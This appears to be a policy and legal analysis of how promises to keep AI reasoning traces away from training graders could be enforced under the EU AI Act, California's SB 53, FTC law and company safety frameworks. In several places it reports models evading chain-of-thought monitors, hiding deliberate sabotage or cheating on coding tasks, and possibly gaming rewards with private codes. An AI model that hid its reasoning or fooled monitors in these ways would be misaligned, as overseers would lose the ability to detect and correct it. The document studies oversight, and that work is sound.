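The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can require a company to hand over documents and any other information needed to check its compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. This power seems broad enough to cover training logs, reward code and raw traces, as long as the AI Office can explain why it needs them.

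The AI Office can evaluate the model if the replies are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. The law (European Commission, *Article 92*) allows access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the rules for these evaluations, adds the model's weights and the systems that host it. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and the company may have to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

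With that access, evaluators could generate new raw traces from the finished model and run their own monitorability tests. They might find it harder to get old traces and grader inputs, because neither text mentions training records. A company could argue that access to a model does not include records of how it was made. The Commission could reply that its list of access types is open-ended and that it can't judge a claim about training without those records. I think the Commission has the better argument, but nobody has tested it.

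The Code requires signatories to keep descriptions of a model's architecture, tests and safety measures for at least ten years after release. It does not specifically require them to keep grader inputs or training logs, so a company could delete these before anyone asked for them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo have agreements with the companies they assess, which might count against them. The AI Office can interview staff and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model, but Article 92 doesn't give it these powers when it investigates only the model.

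When the Commission finds a problem, it can order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond.

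These rules may not cover models that a company never releases. Zhang (2026), in a legal commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, notes that the Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and that its definition excludes models used only for research before then. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack might therefore be exempt. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but this power would not help much if the company had no duties to breach. The gap matters less for models that reach the market, because signatories must describe how they trained them.

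According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies also have more time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. These include Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training put some pressure on its reasoning traces.

### The first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Wright (2026) gives the same date in *AI Round-Up*. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August. Zhang reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed them that day.

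Mätzler writes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a simple request does not require an answer, but Mondaq describes these requests as legally binding and says a model provider risks a fine if it ignores one.

According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The news site Arab48 instead linked the figure of more than 30 to questions about safety and security. It reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing the replies, and noted that a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

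The Code's duties on evaluators' access to traces fall under two of the subjects in the first set, so the AI Office may have asked about that access. There is no public sign that it asked about trace grading, and by early December there was none that it had evaluated a model, restricted one or fined anyone.

The AI Office may prefer to settle problems by negotiation. Before the powers took effect, an official told Soares that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with companies. Several civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers early, and one of their organisers said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Commission also faces pressure from Donald Trump, who has accused the EU of "robbing" American companies through fines under another digital law.

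### If a signatory's graders had seen the traces

Suppose a signatory writes in its Model Report that its graders never see reasoning traces, and believes this is true. Two months after release, an engineer discovers that a fault exposed the traces to them in 8% of training episodes, the same share as in Anthropic's larger error.

Under the Code, the company must update the report if the discovery has "materially undermined" its argument that the model's risks are acceptable. If the company had argued that it would catch sabotage by reading traces, it would clearly need to update the report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. But if it had argued that the model was too weak to do serious harm, it could decide that the discovery did not require an update.

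The routine update might not reveal the error either. Signatories must normally update the report on each of their most capable models every six months, unless the model's capabilities and behaviour have stayed the same since the last report. The rules on serious incidents probably wouldn't apply, because they cover events such as deaths, cyberattacks and damage to infrastructure.

The engineer could tell the AI Office directly. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened a whistleblower channel. The Code mentions non-retaliation against such staff only as an example of a healthy culture, but separate EU law protects whistleblowers.

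Suppose the AI Office sends a formal request asking what share of episodes let graders see the traces. If the company knows about the fault but answers "none", the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply, even if the fault did no harm. If the company answers "8%", it avoids that fine but admits that its Model Report was wrong.

To fine the company for the fault itself, the Commission would have to show that the company had intentionally or negligently breached the Act, most likely by failing to assess and reduce a systemic risk. Redwood's estimate that catching most faulty environments would take little work would support a charge of negligence. The company could reply that it found the fault itself, that other safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and that nobody had shown that the graders reacted to the traces. The AI Office could use Redwood's alteration test to check whether they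 did, but only if the company had kept the necessary records.

I doubt that an honest and quickly corrected error would lead to a large fine, since the Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. The Commission could gain more by accepting a commitment from the company and making it binding, for example a commitment to search every grader's input for traces during training and to keep the inputs for two years. If the company then skipped the searches, the Commission could reopen the case without having to prove that any grader had reacted to a trace.

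## Company safety frameworks and the American laws that bind developers to them

The American rules closest to Europe's are in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a promise about reasoning traces would gain legal force if a developer wrote it into that framework. OpenAI has not done so, and neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has announced such a promise.

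### What the frameworks say about traces

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the European Code. It mentions traces only where it sorts models into three tiers by the risk that people will lose control of them. A model in tier 2 does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring. At tier 3, reading a model's trace no longer reliably shows whether it is evading human control.

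The tiers describe what a model can do and don't limit how OpenAI trains it. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds enough safeguards. Trace grading would therefore matter under the framework only if it made a model so hard to monitor that OpenAI judged the risk unacceptable. OpenAI also calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. GPT-6 Astra hid deliberate errors from a monitor that read only its traces, but could not hide long reasoning from a monitor that read everything. The framework doesn't make clear whether these results count as reliable evasion.

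OpenAI can change the framework fairly easily. Several executives and an internal safety group can propose an update, and the legal department oversees the process. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but the framework does not require either to approve them. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update. If the framework contained a promise about traces, OpenAI could drop it and tell the public up to a month later.

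OpenAI has a second, voluntary document, the *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025. OpenAI (2026) describes it as the foundation of its approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond the law. In August 2026, the company was preparing a new version and expanding its monitoring of reasoning traces, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* listed keeping traces away from automated graders as one of the company's practices. Listing it as a practice is firmer than stating it as an aim, but the statement is not part of the framework that SB 53 makes binding.

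Anthropic also has two documents. When it published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, Anthropic said this would be its framework for SB 53, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The announcement lists sabotage by AI and loss of control among the risks covered but does not mention reasoning traces.

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no commitment about traces either, but two of its provisions could apply to them. One concerns the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to that description or report "noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in a later report. If a Risk Report stated that no reward code reads traces, Anthropic could start grading traces the next day without breaking the policy, as long as it disclosed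 the change, perhaps six months later. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, interprets it where judgement is needed.

Under the other provision, if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and could match it at a similar cost, it promises "a significant effort" to do so. Redwood Research estimated that a process to catch most faulty training environments would take a couple of person-weeks. If OpenAI could show that its automated detector reliably kept traces away from graders, Anthropic would arguably have to try to match it. However, Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong and the improvement significant, and it does not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

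Anthropic has stricter rules than OpenAI for changing its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. The company still issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

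Under the policy, staff can also report suspected breaches, anonymously if they prefer, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Because this review excludes "substantive outcomes", the reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time without checking whether its claims about training were true. Employees who know how training works could spot a false claim, but the July version requires Anthropic to share the fully unredacted reports with only 200 or more employees, rather than with everyone who has regular clearance.

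Google DeepMind has mainly treated reasoning traces as something to monitor. When it revised its framework in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it was exploring automated monitoring to detect models using their reasoning to undermine human control. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company still treated its thresholds for this risk as illustrative and did not say how much of the risk it would accept. The April 2026 version merges misalignment with the risks of automated AI research. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that version, the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

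Google DeepMind's safety team has put considerable work into keeping reasoning traces readable. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) claims that the team's research lets companies keep reasoning transparent for longer than they otherwise would have. Outsiders can evaluate that research, but it does not commit Google to using the methods on its own models.

### Commitments that Anthropic withdrew

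A developer can also drop a seemingly central promise from its written policy. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that omitted this pledge.

Anthropic explained that the overall risk depends on what all developers do. If one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead in highly capable models, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that it does not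 yet match. Under the policy, it may also pause in other circumstances.

The research institute GovAI argued in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi was more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objecting that the new policy did not require models to pass any check before release.

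A company could give the same reason for dropping a pledge about traces. It could fall behind if a rival built cheaper models with architectures that produce less written reasoning, or made its models more useful by grading their traces. Anthropic's 2025 pledge had been the core of its policy for more than two years, yet the company withdrew it openly and without a legal penalty. A pledge about traces is newer, and fewer people would notice if a company dropped it.

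Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that accompanies the policy, is a more directly relevant example. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a plan, first published in February 2026, to inspect a representative sample of the data and rewards used in post-training. Anthropic would check for serious conflicts with its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) announced that it no longer ran the inspection routinely, because the inspection had found nothing that existing reviews missed. A recent repeat on some of the training data had also found nothing.

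This is a reasonable argument for stopping a redundant check. The check might also have missed exposed traces, because a grader that reads a trace can still give a reward that fits the constitution. But the check was the closest thing in Anthropic's public plans to a regular inspection of rewards, and the company could stop it without anyone else's permission. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that its existing reviews are as good, and those reviews missed an error affecting 8% of episodes until the spring of 2026.

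Two other projects on the Roadmap could help an outside auditor more. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have centralised records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for problems. If these records included what each grader received, an auditor could check traces against them. Anthropic has also built a prototype that confirms whether an output came from a particular set of model weights. An auditor could use something similar to confirm that a raw trace came from the released model. Anthropic calls the Roadmap's goals public targets rather than hard commitments, and it has said nothing about using either project to verify claims about traces.

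### What SB 53 makes binding

SB 53 applies in full to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control.

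The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, judges whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside evaluators and handles the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The law lets the company choose its own approach to each of these. It does not mention trace grading, require any level of monitorability or favour one architecture over another. But if a company's framework says that no grader reads its models' traces, the company must comply with that statement, because failing to follow its own framework is a violation.

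The company must review its framework at least once a year. It can change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote that the law ensures that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". This is accurate, but a company can still abandon a commitment publicly, and it does not need a regulator to accept its justification.

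SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The first prohibition also covers statements outside the framework, including in blog posts, system cards and interviews. It would cover a claim about trace grading if the company relied on traces to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI's framework would support the argument that OpenAI relies on traces in this way, since it defines the loss-of-control tiers using chain-of-thought monitoring.

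An exception covers statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. It would probably have protected Anthropic if, before finding its errors, the company had wrongly said that no rewards had depended on traces. The defence would be harder to use now because Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed accidents, OpenAI has shown that software can search for them, and Redwood has estimated that preventing them requires few resources. A company that claimed without checking that its graders never saw traces might be sincere, but its belief would not be very reasonable.

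Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. The law has no rule for counting violations when one faulty grader affects thousands of episodes. If a court counted the fault as one violation, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would owe at most 0.005% of that revenue. The European Commission could fine the same company up to 600 times as much. A suit in California might still hurt the company by forcing it to hand over internal records and explain itself in public.

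The attorney general would first have to find out about the grading, but SB 53 does not establish routine inspections of training or require companies to store grader inputs. Developers must report certain critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model caught hiding sabotage from its trace might qualify, but showing the trace to a grader during training would not.

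### Who may report a breach

The attorney general would most likely learn about trace grading from an employee. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain staff for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Contracts and company rules cannot prevent these reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

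These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety team member would usually qualify, but an engineer who writes graders for spreadsheet tasks might not, even though that engineer is more likely to see a trace in a grader's input. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report a suspected violation of a statute to a government agency. The engineer could rely on that law more easily if the company had promised in its framework to keep traces from graders, because showing a grader a trace would then violate SB 53. If the promise appeared only in a blog post, the engineer would have to explain which law the company had broken.

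The law also protects covered employees only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo, though they may understand a report about grader inputs much better than a state lawyer would. SB 53 would therefore have given little direct protection to the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 if, as they say, the company dismissed them over how they communicated with evaluators.

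### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish a safety framework and banning false statements. It gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. For a promise about reasoning traces, the law mainly adds a second state that could act if California did not.

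Illinois's SB 315 could do more for verification because it requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor checking whether a company has followed its framework needs specific claims to check. If a framework said "no grader reads our models' traces", the auditor would have good reason to ask for a sample of grader inputs and the results of any automated search. OpenAI's current framework contains no such sentence, so an auditor could confirm that OpenAI had sorted a model into a tier by the process it described without ever looking at how the model's rewards worked.

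California's 2026 auditing legislation, SB 813 and AB 1405, concerns AI auditors. Rules for auditors could make their findings more trustworthy, which matters when the evidence is secret and the company pays for the audit. But an auditor can only hold a company to standards that the company has accepted or the law has set, and neither set of standards yet includes a ban on trace grading.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

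A company that breaks a promise made outside its framework may face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, the FTC has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company meant to deceive.

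The statement "no grader reads our models' traces" could mislead people if a grader did read them. A statement that says "we aim to avoid" this is much harder to prove false. An accident would not be enough, so the FTC would need evidence such as messages in which managers approved trace grading while the public statement stayed online. When OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded traces, it said that it still aimed to avoid doing so during reinforcement learning, and its detector is evidence that it meant this. Its April pledge also leaves the word "strong" undefined, which makes a case against the company even harder.

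A company can also mislead by omission. If it kept advertising its aim to prevent graders from reading traces while knowing that they regularly did, the FTC could argue that it had left out the most important fact. This is probably the best way to bring a case over a hedged pledge, but the FTC would have to show what the company knew and when.

The FTC judges a statement from the point of view of its intended audience, and businesses count as consumers for this purpose. OpenAI published its April pledge on a technical blog about alignment, whose readers know the difference between an aim and a guarantee. If a sales brochure said "your security team can rely on our models' unaltered reasoning," a business customer could reasonably take that claim more literally.

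The brochure would also make it easier to show that the statement was material, because the FTC presumes that an express claim affects people's choices. The developer could try to rebut this by pointing out that most customers see only summaries of traces and choose a model for its price and ability. But a bank that uses AI agents to move money might well care whether training had taught them to hide their intentions, especially if the developer had charged more for a model that was easy to monitor.

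The FTC's 2014 case against Snapchat involved a much simpler promise. The company had told users that their messages would disappear, but recipients could save them in several ways. Anyone could test this claim, and it described the product's main attraction. A claim about graders inside a private training run is not easy to test, and most customers have not heard of such graders.

Even if the FTC won, the first penalty would be mild. The agency usually obtains an order that forbids the company from repeating the deception and may require outside assessments for years. The company usually faces fines only if it then violates the order. The assessments could do more than a fine to help verify a pledge, because an assessor could regularly check what graders received.

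### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. The agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord could still help with a monitorability pledge if a company asked its auditor to examine grader inputs and published the result. Outsiders can also check fairly easily whether a company has appointed an auditor, but they can't easily check most pledges about reasoning traces. If a company falsely told customers that it had an independent auditor, the FTC would have a clear factual claim to test. The accord does not make a developer's other promises legally binding, and signatories can leave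 it without penalty.

### One promise in three places

Suppose a large California developer publishes the sentence "No grader reads our models' reasoning traces." In February, while training the company's next model, one team lets a grader read the traces to make them shorter and cheaper, and the team's managers know. The company releases the model in April, and an employee reports this to the attorney general in June. The legal consequences depend on where the company published the sentence.

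If the pledge appeared only in a January blog post, SB 53's ban on false statements would not clearly apply, because the pledge was true when the company published it and the company broke it only in February. The attorney general could argue that leaving the post online after that was misleading, but would also have to show that the post was about managing catastrophic risk. The FTC could make the same argument if the company had shown the post to customers. The company would have a decent defense in both cases.

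If the sentence appeared in the system card for the April model, it described training that had already taken place, and it was false when published. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new model and lets developers include it in a system card, so the attorney general could more easily connect the sentence to the company's duties. The managers' knowledge would defeat the good-faith exception. The attorney general would still have to prove that the falsehood was material, for example by showing that the company had relied on the model's traces to argue that it would catch sabotage.

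If the sentence appeared in the company's SB 53 framework, the company violated the law in February, when the grader read the traces. The attorney general would not need to prove that any statement was false, that a customer had relied on it or that the traces had become less informative. The company could have avoided the violation by deleting the sentence before the run and publishing its reasons within 30 days, but deleting it in March would not undo the violation.

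The difference is greatest if the grader received the traces by accident and nobody knew.

| Where the sentence appeared | Managers knew | Nobody knew |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Possible case over leaving a misleading post online | Very little, unless the company finds the fault and leaves the post unchanged |
| System card | Strong case for a false statement under SB 53, if it was material | Good-faith exception, if the company had reason to believe the sentence |
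| SB 53 framework | Breach of the framework | Still a breach, though probably a less severe one |

SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not the duty to follow the framework, so a company that could not rule out accidents would take a legal risk by putting an absolute promise in its framework. Its lawyers would probably advise leaving the promise out or softening it, which the law would allow. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made this easier by keeping their legal compliance document separate from the one describing their broader ambitions. A promise made only in a voluntary policy like Anthropic's would be in a legal position much closer to that of the blog post.

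Softer wording in the framework would also change the result. If the company had written "we aim to keep traces from graders", the attorney general would have to show that it had not made a real effort. The team's deliberate decision in February would be good evidence that it had not. If a grader had instead read the traces by accident, the company could produce records of an automated search that had failed to find the fault, and it would probably have kept its promise.

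## Proposals for an agreement among competing developers

American law lets a company delete a promise about reasoning traces from its safety framework. A company has most reason to do this when the promise costs money and its rivals have not made the same one. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025) describes this as a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept building models that reason in readable text, but each may fear that a competitor will switch to something cheaper. The report, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements, and sketches ways to verify compliance with each.

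### How large the tax might be

Which of these is needed depends on how the monitorability tax compares with the benefit to society. The tax is the extra cost or lost performance a developer accepts to keep its models monitorable. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's paper on penalising traces, it meant giving up the better behaviour that strong pressure on traces might seem to produce. OpenAI later applied the term to the cost of running a smaller model for longer. Delaney and colleagues are mainly concerned with architectures that would do the same work more cheaply without readable reasoning. A developer could therefore lose little by keeping a promise not to grade traces, but much more by keeping one about architecture.

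If the monitorability tax is small, companies could agree to accept it. If it is larger, a government could require readable reasoning in all sufficiently advanced models, or refuse to buy models that fall below some level of monitorability. A country that feared losing its AI industry to countries with laxer rules would need an international agreement. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a LessWrong post by one of the report's co-authors, calls such an agreement difficult but not impossible, provided the United States and China both see it as in their interest.

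Nobody can measure how much efficiency developers give up by avoiding latent reasoning until models that use it outperform the best ones that write their reasoning down. The co-author informally polled technical AI safety researchers, whose median guess was that latent reasoning would be ten times as efficient by the time AI reaches human-level generality, though their answers varied enormously. The co-author guesses that coordination will probably fail if latent reasoning is more than about three times as efficient. GPT-6 Astra has not settled the matter, because OpenAI has not published what its architecture saved.

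The tax could also rise over time. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* argues that latent reasoning is at a heavy disadvantage when developers spend most of their computing power on pretraining. That disadvantage shrinks as they spend more on later stages such as reinforcement learning.

### When breaking a pledge pays

A developer that considers only its own finances will keep a pledge when

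G < p × L

where G is what it gains by breaking the pledge, p is the chance that someone detects the breach, and L is what the developer then loses.

Suppose a developer spends €1 billion a year running its models, and an architecture that its pledge rules out would do 5% more work per euro. Switching would save about €48 million a year for the same work. If there is a 10% chance of detection, and detection would cost the developer €200 million in lost business, the expected loss is €20 million, which is less than the saving, so the developer has a financial incentive to break its pledge.

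The European Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. Adding a fine of that size raises the expected loss to €80 million, so the developer does better to keep its pledge. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would hardly change the result. Apart from the legal maximums, the figures here and in the table are invented.

| Efficiency of the forbidden architecture | Yearly saving | Chance of detection needed if only reputation is at stake | Chance needed with the fine as well |
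|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times | €48 million | 24% | 6% |
| 3 times | €667 million | Even certain detection is not enough | 83% |
| 10 times | €900 million | Even certain detection is not enough | Even certain detection is not enough |

The table supports the view that norms may be enough when the tax is small, while a large tax requires law. Even when the tax is small, norms work only if outsiders have a reasonable chance of noticing a breach. For the largest tax, a regulator would need a stronger sanction than this fine, such as keeping the model off the market.

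The calculation also assumes that detection always leads to the full fine. If the regulator had only a 40% chance of proving its case and imposing the fine, the expected loss would fall to €44 million, and breaking the pledge would again be profitable even at the smallest tax.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* notes that OpenAI's report of Astra's reduced monitorability attracted considerable scrutiny, but OpenAI released the model anyway. The paper concludes that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. It still favours disclosure, partly because a developer might be more willing to accept the monitorability tax if it could see that its rivals were accepting it too.

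Accidents are different because they are cheap to prevent. Redwood Research estimates that prevention would take a couple of person-weeks, which might cost €20,000. If a company has a 10% chance of such an accident, and the other figures stay the same, its expected loss is €2 million even without a fine, so prevention is clearly worthwhile. However, the public learned of the known accidents from the companies themselves, so p was largely under their control. Heavy penalties for reported accidents would give companies a reason to stop reporting them. An agreement should therefore be lenient towards developers that promptly disclose and fix an accident.

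### Whether to restrict methods or results

In 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, started a debate about what an agreement among developers should require. He proposed that developers use a model internally only if it cannot complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after testers have tried hard to bring out its abilities. The monitor could use any techniques the developer uses in practice, including tools that examine the model's internal activity. He suggested starting with a joint statement from developers or a call for legislation, rather than a full ban.

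He argued mainly that latent reasoning and trace grading are bad almost entirely because they help models hide sabotage. People who think these practices are harmless, or that other tools can make up for the lost information, should be able to show it in the tests. A developer that failed the tests could improve its monitor or undo the change that weakened it. The agreement would not commit anyone to reading traces after better methods appeared.

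The best argument for a rule against an architecture, rather than relying on tests, is that the rule applies before a company has paid to train the model. The company can run these tests only after training, when many of its staff want to release the model. They can argue that the testers pushed the model too hard or that the test doesn't resemble real use. Retraining would be extremely expensive, so the company may settle for a little fine-tuning that improves the score.

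Evidence against an architecture may also arrive too late. Suppose the length of problems a model can solve without a reasoning trace doubles with each generation of ordinary models but triples with each generation of a new design. After one generation, the length has grown to 2 times the original for ordinary models and 3 times for the new design, a difference that could easily be due to better training. After four generations, it has grown to 16 times and 81 times, but by then the company's software and research depend on the new design. Hubinger's side answered that it is easier to persuade a company to withdraw a design once there is concrete evidence of harm.

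Others in the debate disagreed about whether a ban could be precise. One thought "latent reasoning" and "training on traces" were too vague to support consistently enforceable rules, and preferred a test based on results. Another pointed out that architectures allowing unlimited hidden computation over time have an exact mathematical definition. A rule against those architectures would be much easier to write than one against every practice that makes traces less clear.

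The argument about timing is convincing for architecture, because the investment is large, developers must choose early and a definition is available. It is less convincing for trace grading, because a developer can often stop grading traces without redesigning its model, and some kinds of grading may help. *Transparency Disclosures* describes a proposal by Shah and Dragan that fits this difference fairly well. Developers would commit to transparent architectures, or regulators would require them, and anyone who departed from written reasoning would have to show that monitorability had not declined. Training practices would receive closer scrutiny.

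Developers would still need an independent tester to verify their results. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers of its reasoning models only summaries of the reasoning traces, and Google's API returns a cryptographically signed marker instead of the reasoning. A rival that bought access to either company's models could not run most monitorability tests on them.

### Training that makes traces more informative

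The main evidence against a flat ban on trace grading comes from Bakker and Anwar, who rewarded models for informative traces in experiments published in October 2026. For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each with its own output. The training program calculates how likely each output is after its own trace and compares this with the output's average likelihood after all the traces.

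Suppose a model writes four traces, and one of the outputs has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3. The reward is the natural logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.3, about 0.98, which the program then divides by the length of the output. If the output had been equally likely after every trace, the reward would have been zero, because the trace would not have helped a reader predict what the model was going to do.

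A model could game this reward by inventing a private code in which harmless words signal particular outputs. To discourage this, Bakker and Anwar penalise the model if a given trace starts to lead to different outputs. They also focus training on the least informative traces, so the model can't succeed by improving only traces that were already clear.

One experiment started with a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. The table shows the averages before and after the extra training.

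| | Before | After, with the penalty | After, without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the model cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Attempts that solved the task properly | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Other attempts that the monitor wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

Training with the penalty reduced undetected cheating from about 85% of attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed more than half of the remaining cheating.

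In another experiment, a larger open-weight model had learned to write shorter traces, and its average score for clarity and completeness on a set of science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The extra training recovered 56% of the loss while preserving 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The method also helped models whose traces nobody had deliberately damaged.

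Supporters of a flat ban could reply that a model might learn to write informative traces most of the time and still be able to conceal a plan when it mattered. Bakker and Anwar acknowledge that no training objective can rule this out. They reduce the risk by leaving a monitor's verdicts out of the reward, since the model would learn from them what to evade. On the science questions, they found no meaningful increase in the model's control over its traces after adjusting for length.

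Rewards that do use a monitor have had mixed results. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three kinds of training, one of which used such rewards, and monitorability scores generally rose. The improvement varied with the model and the monitor, and two ways of calculating the score sometimes led to different conclusions. Bakker and Anwar cite earlier research in which rewarding a monitor's accuracy had limited and inconsistent benefits. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a framework for predicting which rewards will lead models to hide their reasoning. If it proves reliable for large models, an agreement could ban only those rewards.

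A ban on grading reasoning traces would also miss some causes of damage to monitorability. One is spillover from rewards on outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* tested two remedies for this that improved the balance between monitorability and performance. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies rewards that fail to capture what the developer wants as another cause. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open the possibility that supervising a model's reasoning is right even if it makes the reasoning harder to monitor.

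An agreement could prohibit grading reasoning traces by default but permit exceptions that a developer declares before training. The developer would publish the reward formula, keep the monitors it relies on out of the reward, and let an outsider test the trained model with monitors it had never encountered. An auditor could check the first two conditions by reading the reward code. The exception need not make the ban unenforceable, because the formula used by Bakker and Anwar looks quite different from a grader that searches traces for bad thoughts.

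### Verifying a training run for a rival

Competitors will want stronger evidence than a published statement, but a developer will be especially reluctant to show them its training data. Three technical methods could let a neutral auditor confirm the developer's claims without revealing its secrets to rivals.

The simplest proposal is a committed log. The developer records each episode's trace, grader input and reward, and hashes each record. It then hashes those hashes in pairs and repeats this until a single hash represents the whole log. Rivals can hold that final hash without learning anything about the contents. If an auditor later asks for one record out of a million, the developer can prove that the record was in the original log by supplying about 20 hashes.

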